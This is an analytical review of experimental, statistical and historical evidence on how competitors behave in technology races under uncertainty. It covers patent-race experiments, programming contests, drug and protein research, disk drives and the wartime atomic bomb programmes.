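Several of the models predict that a competitor will give up if it falls clearly behind on a known route, and will leave the searching to others if it can learn from their searches. Researchers have tested both predictions by paying people to play simplified games. They have also run a real programming contest in which only some contestants could read each other's solutions.

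### How far people fall behind before they quit

Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which leaders work harder than followers and tend to pull away, in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*. Players competed over several stages and could change their investment as the race went on, but could not be sure how much progress it would bring. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and races did not drift towards monopoly as the gap widened. Level players did invest more as they neared the end, as the model predicts. But players generally invested more the further they had advanced, for no clear reason, so even this result may not support the theory.

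*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which progress did not depend on luck. It builds on the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, and 94 people played 470 two-player races. In each round, a player could stand still for free, advance one point for 5 Canadian cents or advance two points for 20 cents. If both players invested, each gained an extra point, which represented what firms learn from each other. The first to reach 16 points won C$5.

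As in the original model, a player two or more points behind should quit and the leader should then slow down. Most players did neither when the gap was two points.

| Gap between players | Followers who stood still | Followers at full effort | Leaders at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |
| Theory, for any of these gaps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

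Followers behaved almost exactly as predicted once they were at least five points behind. Their earlier persistence rarely won them the race, since players who started two or four points ahead won about 95% of the time. In the longer races that began with a two-point gap, pairs lost about a fifth of the money they could have earned together.

Players in this experiment lost little by quitting late, because another round at full effort cost only 20 cents and a player who gave up still had to wait for the session to finish. A firm that stays in a race too long loses far more and could use its money and staff elsewhere, so the experiment probably overstates how long lagging firms would stay in a real race. Players' behavior also moved closer to the theory's predictions in the second half of each session, which suggests that some of their persistence came from inexperience.

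The results for effort fit the models better. Level players worked hardest, then leaders, then followers. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less. Zizzo's followers may have kept up with the leaders' spending because they could hope for a lucky run, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

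### Leaving the search to others

Keller and colleagues predict that people will free-ride on each other's efforts when nobody knows whether a search will succeed. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested this with 100 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of two or three. Each player could switch at any time between a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky option that had an even chance of being worthless. If the risky option wasn't worthless, it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, an average of 25 points a second. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

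In some groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or worthless for everyone, so players could learn from each other's results. In the others, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others'. Players who could learn from each other chose the risky option 59% of the time in pairs and 54% in groups of three, compared with 82% and 84% for players who couldn't.

Part of this difference arises because a group that shares its failures becomes pessimistic sooner. To separate this effect from free-riding, Hoelzemann and Klein compared players when the evidence put the chance of a good option between 23% and about 35%. In this range, a lone player should still search, but at least one member of a group has reason to wait. Players who could learn from each other searched about 51% of the time, compared with 78% for those who could not.

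In pairs that could learn from each other, exactly one player was searching 63% of the time, compared with 20% in the other pairs. Players often switched between searching and waiting, so an inactive player, much like a waiting firm in Weeds's model, had not necessarily given up.

Strategy does not explain all of this behaviour. Players who could learn from each other also searched less at the start, when the odds were good enough that everyone should have searched regardless of what the others did. The game was not a race, because nobody lost anything when another player succeeded. A prize for finishing first would give players a stronger reason to search for themselves.

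### When one good option is already known

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies how knowing that one option works, but not whether there is a better one, affects a search. The name refers to the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

In one experiment, 180 people, mostly students, searched for gems in groups of five. Each of five mountains had a 60% chance of containing a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one version, these gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. The players took turns to choose a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. They were paid for both choices, and players who chose the same mountain each received its full value.

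Suppose everyone knows from the start that one mountain contains a ruby. An unexplored mountain is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

on average, so a player who explores one instead of taking the ruby gives up 2. There is a one-in-five chance of finding a diamond, which would be worth 5 more than the ruby in the second round, so exploring brings the player an average gain of only 1. But the other four players could also switch to the diamond, so the group as a whole would gain 5 at a cost of 2. If everyone takes the ruby twice, each player earns 12. If they know nothing at the start, they spread out over all five mountains and earn about 13 each on average.

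The players behaved much as this calculation suggests. Compared with giving them no information, revealing a ruby lowered a group's earnings by about 5% and the share of unknown mountains it explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond, revealing a ruby also made groups 56% less likely to find the diamond. Revealing a topaz had no measurable effect.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then limited how many players could profit from the same mountain. When the limit was three, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by only about 20 percentage points. When it was one, revealing a ruby had no significant effect on exploration, earnings or discoveries.

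A public recipe that works but is not the best possible method is like the ruby. When such a recipe exists, developers are more likely to neglect other routes if latecomers can share the reward, as they often can with a general-purpose technology. In the earlier example with three routes, developers crowded onto the favourite even though only one could win, but all developers on the same route had an equal chance of winning. In the strictest version of the gem game, a latecomer to a mountain gets nothing, like a developer that has no chance of catching the leader on the same route.

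### Publishing methods during a contest

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) comes closest to directly testing how a public method affects competitors. It reports on a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, with 733 participants from 69 countries. About 44% were professionals and the rest were students. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that annotates a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

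Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In the first group, solutions stayed secret until the end. In the second, everyone could read each solution as soon as a contestant submitted it. The third group kept solutions secret for the first week and then made them public. All three groups could see the scores and rankings throughout. Every contestant could therefore learn from a high score that such a result was possible, but only those who could read the solutions could see how it was achieved.

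| Result | Secret until the end | Public from the second week | Public throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The fully public group produced the best solution with the least work. Only 14% of its participants submitted anything, compared with 19% in the secret group. Those who did reported working an average of 10 hours, versus 14 in the secret group. Nearly all of them studied other people's solutions, looking at an average of 34 each.

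Contestants in the public group also tried fewer approaches than those in the secret group, partly because they submitted fewer solutions. But their solutions were more concentrated too, as if divided equally among about seven approaches, compared with about ten in the secret group.

Openness brought the strongest contestants closer together, as Bostrom expected. A contestant at the 90th percentile earned 94% of the winner's score in the public group, but only 66% in the secret group. The median score was about the same in both groups, so many contestants gained little from access to the solutions.

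These results count against the idea that a public route makes everyone race harder. They are closer to Gan's finding that publishing every result immediately slows developers down. The contest does not test the case where a single recipe becomes public and developers can keep their later improvements secret.

First place was also worth less in the public group, $250 a week instead of $500, because half the prize money went to contestants whose earlier solutions the winners had used. The smaller prize may explain part of the fall in entry and effort. Contestants were also competing to have the best solution at a deadline, not to reach a fixed goal first.

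Another limitation is that each rule was tested in only one contest, so a single exceptional programmer could have changed the best score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting openness to produce better solutions in general. A standard comparison of 46 entrants with 33 implies that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, although they describe the difference in entry as statistically significant. The difference in the number of solutions is much larger, and the group that switched to public solutions halfway through falls between the other two on entry, number of solutions, variety and best score.

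### People and language models in an AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in the idealised AI race mentioned earlier. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which advances them by 1, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, however small its lead, but may then lose all its earnings. The probability of this loss is the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development.

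Even at the highest risk, safe development is not the best choice in every round. If a race lasts nine rounds and both companies always choose safe development, they split the prize and each earns 59. A company that makes one unsafe choice while its rival makes none wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything. Its expected earnings are 0.9 × (8 + 2.4 + 100), or about 99.

The human players showed no clear difference in behaviour between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Their choices seemed to depend more on what their opponent had just done, whether they were ahead or behind, and how they had played in the first round. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence than tests planned in advance.

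Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found no common strategy. Models that chose unsafe development equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents. Some could recall the rules but had trouble tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. In races with three to five models, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

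This comparison varied the risk of a setback, but players always knew how far each choice would take them. The game can therefore show how they trade speed against safety on a known route, but not whether uncertainty about the route would keep more of them in the race.

### Small stakes, short games and student players

The table shows how short these experiments were and how little money was at stake.

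| Experiment | Participants | Length | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player race without luck | 94 | ten races in about two hours | C$5 for winning a race |
| Safe and risky options | 100 | six games of about two minutes each | average earnings of A$24 |
| Search for gems | 180 | 20 rounds in about an hour | average earnings of €15 |
| Programming contest | 733 | two weeks | $2,000 in prizes for each group |

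Small stakes are less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of the same game, because the stakes are small in both. In the game with safe and risky options, perfect cooperation within a pair would have raised each player's expected earnings by less than one Australian dollar compared with searching alone. Players still changed their behaviour considerably when they could learn from each other. The direction of such an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to real races than its size.

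Laboratory experiments make it harder to study whether people would leave a race, because participants have set aside the time and have little else to do. The programming contest was more realistic in this respect, since participants could spend their evenings on something else. More than four in five of those who signed up never submitted a solution, even in the group with the highest participation.

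Using students as experimental subjects may matter less in tests of simple tendencies, such as letting others pay for a search, than in tests of predictions that require long chains of reasoning about a rival. A company can hire specialists to do that reasoning, but its managers also answer to investors, and governments to voters and allies. None of the experiments included these pressures, which could keep a laggard in a race or force it out.

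The contest's short duration mainly limits its evidence about newcomers. Two weeks is long enough for a programmer to copy a published solution, but too short for a company to raise money, hire a team and build a computing centre. The contest can therefore show that public methods discouraged some people who were already able to compete, but not how many new competitors such methods would attract over several years.

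## Statistical studies of contests, science and industry

Records of real contests, scientific projects and companies cover thousands of competitors, many with far more at stake than players in laboratory games. In these records, extra rivals discourage competitors less when a problem is uncertain. News about a rival's work can lead competitors to leave or join a race, depending on what they learn from it about their own approach.

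### Extra rivals on routine and uncertain problems

TopCoder, the platform that hosted the experiment on publishing methods, also runs regular contests in which programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Hundreds may take part, so TopCoder divides them into "rooms" of at most 20 people, who compete mainly against each other. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 contests, counting each room's attempt at a problem as one contest. These covered 645 problems tackled by the stronger of TopCoder's two divisions between 2001 and 2007.

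Almost every room had between 15 and 20 competitors. The number varied largely because some people who registered did not turn up, and they dropped out before they knew the problems or their opponents. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings. The comparison comes close to an experiment because room size depended so much on chance.

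They measure a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge it draws on. TopCoder sorts its problems into 16 categories, such as geometry and sorting. About half belong to a single category, and these usually have a standard method of solution. One was about stacking playing cards to overhang the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submitted solutions were correct. Another problem, about a basketball team's chance of scoring, combined three fields. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it, and one competitor wrote afterwards that almost everyone had solved it differently.

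Each extra competitor lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives, since each person has less chance of winning, as in Loury's model. The best performers' scores fell most, by 9.4 points at the 90th percentile.

Adding five rivals, enough to fill a room of 15, had very different effects on the two kinds of problem.

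| Type of problem | Change in the average score | Change in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| One field of knowledge | −40 | −27 |
| Several fields | −12 | +11 |

When nobody knows the best approach, an extra competitor may bring a better one, which helps offset everyone's weaker incentives. The difference between routine and uncertain problems is statistically significant, but the standard errors imply that chance could easily have produced the 11-point gain on uncertain ones. The safer conclusion is that extra rivals made the best solution worse on routine problems and did not clearly harm it on uncertain ones.

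Uncertainty therefore made these competitors less sensitive to the number of rivals they faced. The contests provide little evidence about whether uncertainty would have kept them in a race, because nobody entered or left based on the number of competitors in a room. Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores. Competitors could concentrate harder during the 75 minutes, but they could not hire staff or buy equipment as a company would.

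### Haste on the most promising projects

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank to study how competition affects the speed and quality of research. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which they work out mostly by well-established experimental methods. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality.

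They estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure by predicting its future citations from facts scientists already knew, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

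Hill and Stein also checked whether quality was lower for promising proteins simply because they are harder to work on. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US government funding to deposit a wide variety of structures and have less need to publish first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. If difficulty explained the poor quality, quality should have fallen equally steeply with promise in both groups, but it fell less steeply in the structural-genomics groups. In a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran in several fields of science, researchers who believed that their project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

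These results support the part of the claim about speed that concerns effort. The methods were largely standard, and teams hurried most on the most valuable targets. But having a known method did not narrow the competition to one or two leaders, because those targets also attracted more teams. In Hill and Stein's model, this happens partly because teams cannot see who is ahead.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publishing a protein structure received 21% fewer citations than the winners, so second place still brought a substantial reward. In the models by Reinganum and Doraszelski, a generous reward for the loser slows a race. These scientists hurried despite such a reward, although they might have hurried more if the loser had received no citations.

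Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually meant repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these improvements since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Their findings give some support to the assumption, common in models of AI races, that competitors under pressure take less care. But a poor protein structure is much easier to correct than a disaster, so scientists have less reason to be careful than the developers in those models.

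### When a rival's drug fails

Companies often hide failed projects, but news of a failed drug trial usually becomes public quickly. For another company working on a similar drug, the news can be good, because there is one fewer competitor, or bad, because its own drug may fail for the same reason.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 phase II drug projects between 1997 and 2014, each covering one drug for one disease. Phase II trials are normally the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger treated two drugs as using the same approach if they acted on the same biological target in the same way, since such drugs test the same medical hypothesis. The table shows how much a company's likelihood of stopping its own project changed in the two quarters after a rival's failure.

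| Rival's failed project | Change in the likelihood of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same approach | +109% |
| Different disease, same approach | +17% |
| Same disease, different approach | no clear change |

A failure therefore reduced the number of companies pursuing the failed approach but, on average, did not change the number pursuing other approaches. Where relatively few companies were working on a disease, those using a different approach became less likely to quit after a rival's failure. In a small field, losing one competitor has a larger effect on the others' expected profits.

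The closest failures more than double the rate at which companies stop projects, but the rate remains low. Companies stopped 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so a 109% rise lasting two quarters means that they stop about 5% of projects over that period instead of 2.4%. Nearly all companies carried on even after a drug with the same target had failed against the same disease. They had some reason to, since two such drugs can differ in chemistry and side effects, and the failure of one does not prove that the other will fail.

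Exits did not rise before the news, and after the closest failures they rose within six months. This timing suggests that companies were learning from each other's failures, rather than similar drugs happening to fail at about the same time. Phase II failures did not affect exits among projects that had already reached phase III, the final stage of trials. Krieger explains that the developers of these projects had already resolved much of the uncertainty for themselves.

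Krieger also found that companies were about 24% more likely to abandon a project at any given time when an above-average number of rivals were using the same approach. Companies may be willing to start riskier projects when they expect rivals' results to warn them early of a dead end. A popular route offers more chances to learn from rivals, which adds a reason for crowding to those in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. In the oil-drilling example, the chance to learn from rivals led companies to wait, but drug companies have less reason to do so because their patents are running out in the meantime.

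### Public maps of promising targets

Other news helps competitors find routes that might work. Since the early 2000s, researchers have compared the DNA of tumours with that of normal tissue to find which genes have mutated in each type of cancer. In 2011, for example, a large public study confirmed that mutations in the BRCA genes occur in ovarian as well as breast cancer. Companies were already testing drugs called PARP inhibitors against breast cancers with these mutations, and the study suggested that the same drugs might help patients with ovarian cancer.

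A map of cancer mutations gives drug developers more information than an existence proof, because it shows them where to look, but much less than a recipe for a drug. *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023) measured how companies responded to 168 large mapping studies between 2004 and 2016, across 30,223 combinations of a gene and a type of cancer. After a study reported a mutation, the annual chance of a company-funded phase II trial for that combination rose by 66%, from about 1.4% to 2.4%. The increase was 154% for mutations that probably drive the growth of the cancer, and 38% for those that are probably harmless.

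It is less clear which companies gained the most, because the answer depends on how we measure the increase.

| Type of trial | Increase in the yearly chance of a trial | Increase relative to the earlier chance |
|---|---|---|
| New use of a drug already tested or approved | 0.63 percentage points | 64% |
| Novel drug | 0.33 percentage points | 64% |
| Funded by companies with little earlier genetic research | 0.63 percentage points | 51% |
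| Funded by companies with much earlier genetic research | 0.25 percentage points | 89% |

Kao concludes that the maps especially helped companies that already had a suitable drug and companies with little genetic information of their own. Both conclusions are based on increases measured in percentage points. In relative terms, trials of existing and novel drugs grew equally, and the better-informed companies increased their trials more than the others. The maps therefore encouraged all these kinds of trial, but it is unclear from these figures whether the maps helped weaker competitors catch up.

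The news led companies to test drugs against more targets. Kao's main measure is whether any trial took place for a given gene and cancer, so it does not count the companies competing over each target. Kao also compares genes within the same type of cancer, so if companies moved trials from genes without a reported mutation to genes with one, the total would have grown by less than 66%.

In the gem experiment, news of one good option discouraged players from exploring others. A cancer map differs because it reveals many promising targets at once, none of which is yet a working treatment. Companies still had to find out which targets would lead to a useful drug, and each could pursue different ones.

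### Followers and losers in industrial races

Disk-drive manufacturers competed for decades to store more data in less space. Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This remained true after Lerner adjusted for technological opportunities, shortages of finance and company turnover. The pattern was weaker when there were many entrants or when companies made drives for their own use. Lerner suggests that rivalry may matter less in these situations.

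Lerner's finding conflicts with the prediction that leaders work harder and pull away. It agrees with models in which followers invest more, but Doraszelski designed one of those models partly to explain evidence from this industry, so the finding is not an independent test of that model.

A leader may also be slow for reasons unrelated to its position in the race. Igami studied disk-drive companies between 1981 and 1998 and found that established ones were slower to innovate than newcomers, despite having lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Their reluctance to launch new drives that would take sales from their old ones explained at least 51% of the gap in timing. A developer with no older product to protect would not have this reason to delay.

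The age of a technology may also affect competition. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models successive product generations and finds support for the model in disk-drive data from 1977 to 1997. In the model, small companies sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation, but license their improvements to a mature one, which leaves the existing leaders in place. Newcomers therefore have their best opportunity when a new generation begins.

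Patent races are harder to observe, because the loser usually leaves no patent behind. The best-known case is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed on 14 February 1876. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) identify losers from rejected applications. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second company may apply for the same invention without knowing about the first application. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn call two such applications "patent twins" if the companies filed them at nearly the same time.

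The study found that 10–11% of patents were part of a race of this kind, and that such races were particularly common in information technology. Many companies therefore stay in a race until the invention is ready to patent. This is evidence against the most extreme form of preemption, in which a tiny lead always makes the other company quit. But a company that gives up early never files an application, so the method cannot measure how often preemption happens. It may also count some coincidences as races, since two companies can make the same invention without knowing about each other.

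Losing did not usually drive a company out of the field. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and did 14% more of it. Thompson and Kuhn regard these figures as minimum estimates. The winners' later work also stayed closer to the patented invention, which suggests that the losers were looking for ways around it. A patent can encourage a variety of approaches by preventing rivals from using the winner's. Winning a single race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits, and the largest companies won and lost in roughly equal numbers.

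### How well the measures capture uncertainty

None of these researchers could observe uncertainty directly. The table lists what each study compared and how the comparison relates to what the competitors did not know.

| Study | What it compares | Relation to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | problems from one field and from several | a proxy for route uncertainty |
| Hill and Stein | proteins with more and fewer predicted citations | mainly reflects the size of the prize |
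| Krieger | projects before and after a rival's failure | news that a route may not work |
| Kao | genes with and without a reported mutation | news that a route may work |
| Lerner | companies ahead and behind | position in the race |
| Thompson and Kuhn | winners and losers of patent races | the outcome of the race |

Only Boudreau and colleagues compare more and less uncertain problems. Their proxy for uncertainty, whether a problem combines several fields, may also capture difficulty, and people may respond differently to extra rivals on a hard problem even if they know exactly how to approach it. Krieger's and Kao's studies of news partly avoid this issue because they compare the same kind of project with and without new information. But neither study measured how uncertain the companies were beforehand, so we cannot tell how much uncertainty it takes to keep a given number of competitors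 in a race.

The prizes also differ from a general-purpose technology. A cancer drug treats a limited group of patients, and patents protect its developer from imitators. Many companies can afford a phase II trial, which costs up to about $20 million according to Kao, so news of a promising target can attract competitors that could not afford a very large computing centre. Disk drives are the closest match, because they improved over many generations and were part of a general-purpose technology, the computer. But the disk drive studies all cover one industry, so they provide less evidence than the same number of studies of different industries would.

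These studies also include no case in which a complete working method became free for everyone to use. The protein researchers already had standard methods, and the cancer maps identified targets without providing treatments. A patent publishes a method but bars rivals from using it.

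## Weapons races after a public breakthrough

A government that invents a weapon cannot sue to stop other governments from building one, as a company can when someone copies its patent. After scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, any state with enough physicists, uranium and money could try to build an atomic bomb. The race that followed shows how states respond when they all learn of a breakthrough at once, and when one of them later succeeds in public.

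### Five programmes from one discovery

A nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard had this idea in 1933 and kept it secret. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only one other person thought of it in the next six years. After the news of fission, the splitting of atoms, three physicists thought of it independently within about a week.

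In April 1939 a French team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project. Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan also set up programmes, so publication drew more countries into the race even though nobody knew whether a bomb was practical.

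The main doubt was how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated 44 tons. Less than a year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, estimated that a pound or two would be enough if the bomb used only uranium-235, a rare form that splits easily. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of uranium, most of it uranium-235.

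Errors in these estimates could keep a project going. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee estimated that a plant to make uranium bombs would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Ord also points out that the Americans began work on a plutonium bomb before they knew how hard it would be to detonate. If they had known, they might have abandoned an approach that eventually worked very well.

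### Why the other programmes fell behind

France dropped out when Germany occupied it in June 1940. Britain had the best theory but, according to the Department of Energy (2010), could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, and reluctantly joined the American one. The Soviet Union gave its research a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and by 1943 it had only about 20 scientists on the project.

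The United States was also slow to commit. The head of its uranium committee filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British programme flew over to find out why nobody had replied. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942, and more than 100 times as much in the next three.

Germany, by contrast, gave its uranium research lower priority. In the winter of 1941–42, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the army's ordnance office reviewed the research. The historian Walker writes that the office decided the work could not affect the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian research council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reached a similar conclusion in June 1942 and put large sums into the V-2 rocket instead.

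Germany's leaders worried more about timing than feasibility. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had told them that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of unimaginable power, but he did not promise a bomb in time to win the war, and a later one was worth little to them. He still persuaded them to keep funding small-scale research by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Uncertainty about a rival thus kept the German project going but did not make it a serious contender.

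Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942, and thinks the Germans did what they could with the materials they had. In reply, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never began a bomb programme, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function, something Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. It estimates that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had started a crash programme by about mid-1940, but that a uranium bomb was never feasible. The electricity for one American uranium separation plant cost about as much as Germany's entire nuclear programme.

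Popp and colleagues also dispute a well-known explanation for the German failure. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, and the Americans used graphite. Ord writes that the Germans rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water from Norway. Popp and colleagues think the measurement was correct, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. These disputes affect estimates of how close Germany could have come to succeeding, but both sides agree that the German state never paid for the necessary industry.

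War and shortages determined which programmes could continue. None withdrew because a rival had taken a visible lead, so the wartime race provides no clear example of preemption.

### Why the Manhattan Project tried everything

The Americans knew of two materials that might fuel a bomb. One was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. The other was plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists could separate plutonium much more easily, but in 1940 nobody had built a working reactor.

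| Method | How it worked | What happened | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | uranium gas passed through tiny holes, the lighter part slightly faster | plant began operating in January 1945 | 26% |
| Electromagnetic separation | magnets bent the paths of lighter and heavier atoms differently | production began in November 1943 | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion | a temperature difference partly separated the atoms | used for a small first step | 1% |
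| Centrifuge | spinning pushed heavier atoms outwards | cancelled in November 1942 | small |
| Reactor | ordinary uranium turned into plutonium | supplied the Nagasaki bomb | 20% |

In 1940 the uranium committee recommended funding every approach until the best one emerged, according to a government history published by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office. A review in May 1942 still found no approach ahead of the others. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the reviewers had orders to consider all the approaches regardless of cost, and that they recommended pursuing them all as fast as possible.

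By October 1942 James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was calling the centrifuge the "weakest horse", according to the Nuclear Museum. The project dropped it the next month and moved three other methods to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. Nelson's case for parallel research depended on cheap prototypes that show which design to complete. The project's managers instead paid for several complete plants because they feared that Germany might finish first if they took time to test.

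The Americans developed a uranium bomb in case the much more complicated plutonium design failed. The two bombs were ready for use within three days of each other, but the uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs. In hindsight, the Americans could have saved most of the budget by pursuing only plutonium, but they could not have known this in 1942.

Trying every promising approach also left rivals little chance of winning by choosing a different one. The exception was the centrifuge, the best way to enrich uranium, which even a very rich developer gave up on too early. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work with fairly minor changes, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods.

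### What Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and spies revealed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. It already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. The Smyth Report, an official account that the US government released on 12 August 1945, described how to build reactors, make plutonium and separate uranium isotopes. Spies supplied much of the remaining information from the American project.

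| Date | Source | What Soviet scientists learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | spies | Britain's main findings on the bomb |
| March 1943 | spies | reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima | an atomic bomb works |
| August 1945 | Smyth Report | which methods of producing bomb material the Americans had used |
| September–October 1945 | spies | details of the plutonium bomb's design |

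Governments had been reluctant to spend huge sums on an atomic bomb that might fail, and Hiroshima showed them that one could work. Ord compares their earlier position to an auction in which every bidder pays, including those who win nothing. The bombing removed Soviet leaders' remaining doubts about feasibility, and Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme immediately afterwards. However, Soviet leaders already knew from their spies that others were working on a bomb, and had expanded their own project in 1942.

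Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, commissioned the Smyth Report to make clear what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Anyone could buy a copy, and Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions one that cost 35 cents. The report gave only partial instructions for building a bomb, leaving out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. The Soviets already knew most of its contents and used it mainly to check what their spies had told them. They also compared two editions line by line and noticed that the second omitted a sentence about a problem that can shut a reactor down. They inferred from the omission that the problem was important.

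Espionage sometimes helped by revealing only that something was possible. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly through the material that slows neutrons, and had correctly calculated that these would not run on natural uranium. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were working on natural-uranium reactors. They reconsidered and almost immediately found the right design, with lumps of uranium spaced through the material. They also went back to a 1940 American article they had overlooked for three years, which pointed towards plutonium.

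Estimates of the time spying saved the Soviets usually range from one to two years. Without it, their first test might have come in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after the American one. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two years, mainly because spies gave the Soviets information about plutonium in March 1943. Without spies, they could have read about it in the Smyth Report in August 1945. Publication could therefore partly replace espionage, and the delay could have been longer if the Americans had kept both the report and their laboratories secret.

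Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can reliably measure how much espionage helped the Soviets, because their scientists repeated all the work themselves. He adds that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that on their own. Fortune (2023) instead emphasises the design and describes the 1949 bomb as a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Both accounts can be right, since a copied design can't be used without uranium or plutonium. The evidence on espionage is still growing, and *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that researchers identified another spy at the project more than 70 years later.

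The historian Michael Gordin gives more weight to materials and political power. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he explains that Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and that the resulting uranium shortage and the ruined Soviet economy slowed the Soviet project most. Stalin overcame these problems by forcing the economy to support the bomb project, regardless of the harm to civilians, and by taking factories from Eastern Europe. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year.

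The most likely explanation is that information showed the Soviets what to build and made them willing to pay for it, while industry and uranium determined how quickly they could finish. Scientists who opposed secrecy in the late 1940s argued that Hiroshima had already revealed the only real secret, that a bomb could work. Groves thought that keeping practical know-how secret could still delay a rival. The Soviet case partly supports both views, because secrecy may have delayed a determined rival but did not keep it out of the race.

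### A known route with an unknown timetable

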